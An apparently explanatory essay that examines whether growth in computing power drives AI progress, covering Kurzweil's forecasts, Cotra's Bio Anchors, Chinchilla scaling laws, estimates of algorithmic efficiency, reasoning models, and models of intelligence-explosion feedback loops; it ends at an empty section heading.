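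Kurzweil expected the software to take about ten years longer than the hardware, so he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's public bet on the date requires two-hour interviews, a much harder test, so he hasn't won yet, but his prediction now looks more plausible.

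Kurzweil's explanation has held up less well. He thought the software would come from reverse engineering the brain, as scans grew sharper every year. Today's language models come from training on text, and their design borrows only loosely from neuroscience. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also notes that in his book, Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but that he never compares the speed of that growth with that of the hardware.

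AI Impacts also reconstructs how Kurzweil reached 2045 for the Singularity. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then add 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects each year's production to be a billion times greater, which he calls the Singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the Singularity should require a billion times human capacity if matching that capacity a decade earlier isn't enough. Kurzweil's threshold is a matter of choice, like Son's 30 billion.

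Kurzweil argued that errors in estimating the computing power needed to match the brain would hardly matter, because even a thousandfold underestimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. That assumes computing power doubles about every ten months. If it doubled every two years, the delay would be twenty years.

In 2015 the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa made a similar forecast by comparing smartphones with the brain. Makers of the newest phones advertise a few times 10^13 low-precision operations a second, which is close to Moravec's estimate for the brain but well short of Carlsmith's. The AI models people use on their phones mostly run in data centres. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared brain estimates with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, so his forecast remains open until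 about 2033.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, improved the method by estimating the compute needed to train a human-level model rather than to run one. Her forecast, usually called *Bio Anchors*, works like this:

1. Estimate the training compute in several ways, each "anchored" to something in biology, and weight the answers by how plausible they seem.
2. Project how much companies will spend on training and how much compute each dollar will buy.
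3. Allow for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. Compute adjusted in this way is called effective compute.
4. Find the year when the effective compute available passes the amount required.

One anchor is the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much, and GPT-4 didn't match an adult in every ability, so this anchor is too low. Another is the computation performed by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms. The anchors in between are based on training a model about as large as the brain on tasks that last seconds, days or years.

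Cotra's central date was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the original date is no longer plausible, but that most of the assumptions behind it have held up. AI did improve mainly through more compute, and Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close.

Cotra's main mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the oldest had halved every 16 months. That implies progress of 68% a year, but Cotra lowered the figure because she thought progress would be slower on a broad, unfamiliar task than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander cites a later estimate of 200% a year, or a tripling. He explains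 that matching an old image model was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that methods improve much faster at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged that she had researched this part of the model least.

Alexander says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Her forecast required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^12), which takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. Her model is more complicated, but this calculation shows why one growth rate could move the date so far. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters less, because if it were ten times too low, the forecast date would be only one year later at the faster rate and about two years later at the slower one.

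In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version, and the date moved to 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches current opinion, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't confirm the date, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same data. The biological requirement itself is still untested.

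Critics at the time disagreed about what was wrong with Cotra's model. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought it looked complicated but depended on one or two rough guesses. He mostly meant Moore's law, but also mentioned algorithmic progress, where the error turned out to be. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain growth rates, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

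Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He thought nobody knew enough to connect a brain's calculations with a machine's, and that some new approach would make the numbers irrelevant well before 2050. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened, though he counts models that calculate for longer before they answer as a smaller change around 2024. Yudkowsky's defenders see those models as the kind of surprise he had predicted. Yudkowsky was probably right that the 2050s were too late a forecast, but he offered no calculation that others could correct, whereas Crox could correct Cotra's by replacing a few numbers.

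### Did the experts who ignored hardware do better?

Some AI researchers made much worse forecasts than Moravec or Cotra. In the early 1970s Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Those computers performed about a million instructions a second. No one has found a way to run anything like a modern language model on such a machine, and an H100 is a billion times faster. In the 1990s, according to Moravec, many veteran researchers thought intelligent machines were centuries away. His own forecast of the 2020s, and even Cotra's of the 2050s, now look much more accurate.

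Moravec's record is less impressive if one includes his earlier forecasts. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about twenty, with the sort of effort that went into weapons laboratories. Nobody made either effort, so the forecasts were never properly tested. His estimate of the power required also grew a hundredfold, from 10^12 to 10^14, and each decade computers became cheap enough to meet the higher target in time.

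His best evidence came from the history of software, not from comparisons with the brain. At the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 million instructions a second, good programs for reading printed text used rules that people had written for recognising parts of letters. Past 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from their data. Speech recognition had changed in the same way. Faster computers had let learning replace hand-written rules in one field after another, and roughly the same thing happened later with language. But this history doesn't show how fast a computer must be for a program to become generally intelligent.

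## Does more computing alone produce general intelligence?

Richard Sutton, who argues that AI should learn from its own experience, generalizes from the kind of history Moravec described. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claims that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

His evidence comes from several fields. Many chess researchers tried to build good players' understanding into their programs, but the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching a huge number of positions. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural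 networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. Building human knowledge into a program then helps in the short term, but progress levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the elaborate one. He names two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing: search (trying many possibilities and keeping the best) and learning from data.

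Sutton's examples are good evidence that capable AI needs a lot of computing, but weaker evidence that computing alone is enough. He chose fields in which relying on more computing had worked, and in each of them someone also had to find a method that could use the extra power. Modern vision networks still contain some human knowledge, such as the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

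### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton doesn't quantify how much extra computing helps. For language models, researchers can estimate this with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. Size and data also determine the training compute, which by the earlier rule is six operations per parameter per token. Predicting the token takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

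At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra error from the model's limited size and limited training data. Together they make up the reducible error, which more training compute can shrink.

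The formula also shows how to divide compute between model size and training data. Under Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on far less data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

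The constants published for the Chinchilla scaling formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 results from the coloured dots on a chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. The Chinchilla team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorted the predictions.

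| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays almost constant as compute grows because the two exponents are nearly equal.

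Suppose a developer had 100 times Chinchilla's compute and used it for ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives:

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Error from limited size | 0.081 | 0.037 |
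| Error from limited data | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible error | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Total error | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The reducible error falls to 44% of its previous value, or to about 50% with the original, unrounded constants. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, the largest training runs grow 100-fold in just under three years.

With 100 times the compute, the total error falls by only about 4%, because most of it is irreducible. An error of 1.974 is equivalent to choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens at each step. The extra compute reduces the number of tokens to 6.6, and a perfect model would reduce it to 6.2.

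Returns on compute also diminish. Cutting the reducible error to a tenth of Chinchilla's would take about 400,000 times as much compute. It would take a lot of text too, since even 10,000 times the compute requires 140 trillion tokens, nearly half of the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

These figures are extrapolations, because a model with 700 billion parameters is over forty times larger than any in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their results, which means that results from small models don't perfectly predict those from large ones. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models kept learning in extremely long training runs, but more slowly than scaling laws predict. This matters because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter to make them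 cheap to run. The pattern of steady but diminishing returns is still among the best evidence that more compute improves AI.

### From lower error to new abilities

The formula predicts an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A model could get better at predicting song lyrics without getting better at chemistry. Even a fairly large improvement in a rare skill might barely change the average.

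Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time. Its success rate on the task rises to 36% with 95% accuracy per step, and to 82% with 99% accuracy. Steady improvement in each step can therefore look like the sudden appearance of an ability, which researchers call emergence. Someone who knew only the average error couldn't predict when the ability would appear. Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

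A September 2026 experiment on small models found lower prediction error without greater ability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the training recipes of two older models, GPT-2 and the later NeoX. The NeoX recipe predicted unseen text better, but with the largest training budget it scored worse than the GPT-2 recipe on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The benchmark scores were noisy, so this may be partly chance.

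Predicting text is also a narrower goal than general intelligence. A model with no reducible error would predict as accurately as possible how people's sentences continue, which would take a great deal of knowledge and reasoning. But it might still lack the physical knowledge that LeCun says people rarely write down, and the formula does not measure the ability to discover things no one has written yet.

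### Separating better methods from more hardware

AI developers improved their methods over the same years in which they used more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in the history of AI. Johannes Fichte and two colleagues separated them directly in an older field, using programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran modern programs on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), so twenty years of better methods had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

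Results for other older fields are similar. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the image recognition study that Cotra relied on, cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

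Researchers usually express algorithmic progress in language models as an efficiency gain. If a model needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a level of performance that used to take 10^25, the gain is tenfold.

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, with the effect growing by a fixed percentage each year, and fitted the growth rates to the models' published errors. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore nearly tripled each year, which is about the rate Alexander used to correct *Bio Anchors*. They still found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

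Their calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell from the fit which of the two improved their models. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the true rate could be much faster or slower than the estimate, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that it might be as much as nine times slower.

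A simpler approach is to choose a level of capability and track how much training compute models need to reach it. The results vary widely because few models fall at the same level. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a gain of about 244 million times a year.

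The estimated rate of improvement in methods also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that this choice can change the estimate by about a factor of ten. An easy target makes better methods look less important, because early models could reach it with a bit more compute, whereas a hard target makes methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

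Estimates from 2025 are higher than the earlier ones but just as uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale so that models can be compared over longer periods. An old model that took only an easy test can be compared with a new model that took only a hard one, as long as a third model took both. Epoch AI reports that the paper's main approach gives an efficiency gain of 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×, while two other approaches give 10× and 20×. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, put the gain at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

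### Where the gains came from

The high estimates seem hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. Epoch AI points out that a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 (2024) about a million times more efficient than GPT-2 (2019), though the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by replacing individual parts of a small modern language model with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the combined gain over an older design was 7.9-fold.

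That older design is the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, which processes all the tokens in a passage together during training and which nearly all language models now use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. By extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they split the total efficiency gain like this:

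- Moving from LSTMs to transformers: 352 times
- Dividing compute between size and data as in Chinchilla: 3.7 times
- Everything else they counted: 2.6 times

These factors multiply to about 3,360, or growth of 2.1 times a year since 2012. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, and both help much more when a developer has a lot of compute. Progress that earlier studies credited to a stream of new ideas may therefore have come largely from using two old ideas with ever more compute.

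In their results, the measured rate of efficiency gain also depends on which model is the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If developers train mixture-of-experts models with more compute each year, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the same models' gain over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

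The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experimental models had at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred thousand times less than the scale to which the conclusions apply. LSTMs might also do better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks caused much of the progress. Patel and Han tried to measure its contribution by training small models on combinations of seven training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Using the newer text improved the models as much as using 12 times as much compute would have, while the newer recipes were equivalent to 3.7 times as much. Most of the gain from text came from better filtering of web pages. Careful filtering may matter less for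 large models, which have room to learn from worse text as well.

Patel and Han think the recipes' main contribution was making it possible to train larger models. Training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, and many design changes were made to overcome these problems. Such changes seem to save little compute when measured at a small scale.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Basis |
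|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5–64 | Published results, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2–50 | Many benchmarks on one scale |
| Scher of MIRI | 20 | 2–200 | Compute needed for a fixed capability |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | Overall judgement, including later training stages |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | – | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 | Small experiments, including data |

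(The range for the 2024 study is wider here than in the original paper because Epoch AI uses a later calculation with updated data.)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, its share of the growth in effective compute depends heavily on how fast methods improve. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 70% of the growth if methods double in efficiency each year, 59% if they triple and 35% if they improve 20 times. Compute is therefore a major cause of progress on all these estimates, but it is unclear whether it is the larger one. The split also assumes that compute and methods contribute independently, which the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives good reason to doubt.

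### GPT-5 and the compute used for reasoning

AI models sometimes become more capable without using more training compute. Until 2025, each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model just before it, but did better on many useful tasks, including programming.

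GPT-4.5's extra compute produced roughly the expected improvement. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits the relation between compute and benchmark scores to Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of each other and so used similar methods. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, did as well as that relation predicts or better. But OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

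The cheaper way to improve models was through post-training, the work developers do after pre-training, which is the main stage of learning from text. Post-training had typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Around September 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning in post-training to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training achieves the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its rough illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train.

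GPT-5 is good evidence that a better method can beat a larger training run, but not that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. It also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months and at that rate would soon take up much of the budget, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

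Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because its parameters aren't being adjusted. With 100 billion parameters, a short answer of 200 tokens takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same question takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, which is about fifty times as much and takes an H100 around two seconds at full speed. Training such a model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as 600 million of these long answers.

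Long reasoning is close to what Sutton calls search, since the model can try an approach, detect a mistake and try another. Reasoning models are therefore a poor counterexample to the bitter lesson. They show that training compute alone doesn't measure all the computing behind an AI system.

### A faster rise in measured capability

The same problem affects a broader measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the approach of Ho and colleagues (2025). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Capability sped up while the training compute of the best models grew slowly. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5.

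Reasoning models are a plausible explanation for why the index speeds up in April 2024, although developers didn't have the new methods until about five months later. With only a few leading models a year, a fitted turning point can easily be off by that much. Better training data may also have contributed.

Even if reasoning models caused the change, more computing may still have contributed, because these models use more compute in post-training and in every answer. Epoch AI could check this by plotting the index against all the compute that went into each score, but companies don't publish enough figures for that. The index's faster rise shows that new models are passing harder tests sooner, but its points are units of a statistical scale, and nobody knows how many of them separate today's models from general intelligence.

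### The software around a model

Comparing results for a single model avoids some of these difficulties. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, requires an AI system to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

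Both scores came from the same trained model, so its training compute can't explain the 37-point gap. Changing the software around the model took it from failing over a third of the test to passing almost all of it. This supports treating software as a separate cause of capability, and it means any single score is an unreliable measure of what a model can do.

The comparison doesn't rule out that extra inference compute contributed to the higher score. A harness that preserves more of the model's earlier work might increase compute by letting the model reason for longer, or reduce it by avoiding repeated steps. A fair test would give both harnesses the same compute for each environment. It is also unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other tasks, and the foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

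### Compute also pays for better methods

Someone who thinks compute is the main driver of progress can reply that developers also need compute to find better methods, because they find them by running experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. On this view, compute helped produce the method behind GPT-5.

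Large experiments are often necessary because small ones mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many new ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work only at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time because the model was too weak to benefit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, so a researcher without much compute would discard them.

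The reply is convincing but incomplete, because an experiment only tests an idea that someone has already had. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with checkable results. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Building these environments requires money and skilled labour as well as computing.

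Compute helps researchers find better methods, and methods such as the transformer let developers make good use of more compute. Asking what share of progress came from each is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Researchers can still ask what happens when only one of them changes. It is important to know how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research, because this affects whether AI progress can become self-reinforcing.

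### What "alone" can mean

In the strictest sense, computing alone would mean adding chips while keeping the data and the methods the same. The scaling law suggests that this soon stops helping much. If a developer used 100 times Chinchilla's compute on a larger model but kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens, 58% of the reducible error would remain, compared with 44% if the data grew too. Even an infinitely large model would still have 48% of it. (Training on the same text several times would help a little, but the formula leaves this out.)

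In a looser sense, "more computing alone" means that the data can grow too and only the basic method, such as the transformer, stays fixed. Scaling laws describe this case, and they predict steady improvement in text prediction. No one has used these laws to calculate how much compute would make a model generally intelligent, or shown that any amount would be enough. Developers haven't tested the idea either, since they kept changing their methods and data as they added compute.

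Sutton himself expects only that, as computing gets cheaper, people will find general methods that can use it, and that these will eventually outperform other methods. The history of AI since his essay mostly supports him, but his claim depends on researchers continuing to find such methods, and he gives no date. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is closely associated with scaling, also seems to think ideas matter again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026 on.

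No result so far supports the claim that more computing power alone produces general intelligence. Son relied on that claim in 2017 when he inferred a chip's IQ from its number of transistors. Every major gain described here required someone to supply new data or a better method along with the computing power.

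## When does growth in hardware become an intelligence explosion?

Son's fifth premise, a sudden burst of superintelligence, requires each doubling to take less time than the last. Kurzweil tried to derive this acceleration from the growth of computing.

### Kurzweil's derivation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil works with two quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. His argument goes like this:

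1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. The speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth.

Kurzweil adds that the resources people spend on computing also grow exponentially, which makes the result a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He thought the data showed this, because computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the time he wrote. Since then, $1,000 computers have fallen well short of his forecasts.

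Kurzweil's result depends on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which treats computers as the only researchers. In 2005 people designed the chips, and a computer twice as fast didn't give them twice as many ideas. If a fixed number of engineers had added knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge and computing power would both have grown linearly. Kurzweil's equations assume a feedback loop between the two from the start, so they can't show that hardware growth creates one.

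Growth also depends on how much computing power engineers gain from new knowledge. If they needed four times the knowledge to double computing power, then computing power would rise by only a fixed amount each year, even with computers doing all the research. Kurzweil considered his own assumption about this relationship conservative, since separate inventions tend to multiply each other's effects.

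He also considered formulas that grow even faster. If dW/dt equals W², for example, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. He rejected this because he couldn't see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. He preferred W × log W, which gives a double exponential. He justified it with an estimate of how the internet's value grows with its number of users, but offered no evidence that chip design follows the same rule.

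### Hardware growth without feedback

Economists have a standard equation for research that leaves open who does the work. For AI software it reads:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the software level, and doubling it halves the compute needed for the same result. R is the research input, which can include people, AI systems and compute for experiments, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 0.7, doubling the research input makes progress 1.6 times as fast, because some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. At β = 1, a research team of fixed size makes progress half as fast each time the software doubles.

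If people still do all the thinking, exponential growth in hardware produces only exponential progress in software, however fast the hardware grows. Suppose hardware growth doubles research input every year. The extra research raises software's growth rate while harder problems lower it, and the two effects soon balance. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, software settles into doubling every 17 months. If research input doubled twice a year instead, software would settle into doubling every 8.6 months.

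### When AI does the research

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in proportion to S. The equation becomes:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, better software raises the growth rate. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of 12 months and keeps β at 1.

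| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

AI does all the research in every column, but progress accelerates only in the column for λ = 1.2. Full automation therefore isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Kurzweil's derivation corresponds to λ = 1 before he adds growing resources.

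At λ = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity, but Son uses the word differently. Researchers who use these equations expect them to fail before then.

Hardware growth makes a large difference once AI does the research. If the stock of chips doubles every year, software progress in the λ = 0.7 case no longer slows down. Software eventually doubles about every five months, compared with 17 months when people did the research. A weak feedback loop like this one multiplies the effect of new hardware, but growth remains exponential rather than explosive, whereas a strong loop makes software progress accelerate even if the stock of chips stays fixed.

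A λ above 1 is hard to believe, because it means twice as many researchers make more than twice the progress. The philosopher Toby Ord limits λ to 1 for this reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But the accelerating column would look the same with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, because its doubling times depend only on the difference between λ and β.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's analysis of three subfields of AI research, where central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

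Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which seems implausible. Compute was also growing during the years the estimate covers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason the true ratio could be lower. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training.

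The equation also treats a better AI as a larger workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The objection is good, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. A million copies of a mediocre AI may add very little, while an AI that can do research no earlier model could do may add more than the equation predicts.

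### Three feedback loops

AI could improve AI through better software, better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as separate feedback loops and gives rough odds that each would accelerate on its own if AI did all the work.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds of accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
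| Software | Improves algorithms, data and tools | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Adapting factories and making the chips, many months | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Building factories, years | 80% | 10^5 times on Earth |

Only the chip technology and chip production loops involve better or more hardware. Forethought expects the software loop to come first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff. Chip design depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and hardware experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

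The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so growth is at least exponential until materials run short, and any improvement in the robots makes it accelerate. But a new chip factory takes years to build. The software loop is much faster, but it can accelerate only if new ideas don't become too hard to find.

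The odds don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles, and Forethought calls the numbers very rough. It considers several outcomes plausible. For example, software might quickly improve about a thousandfold and then slow down, with the hardware loops taking over much later.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add a financial loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This is already happening, and it works with human engineers and ordinary factories. It is slower than the software loop. For now, AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue.

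### The time each round takes

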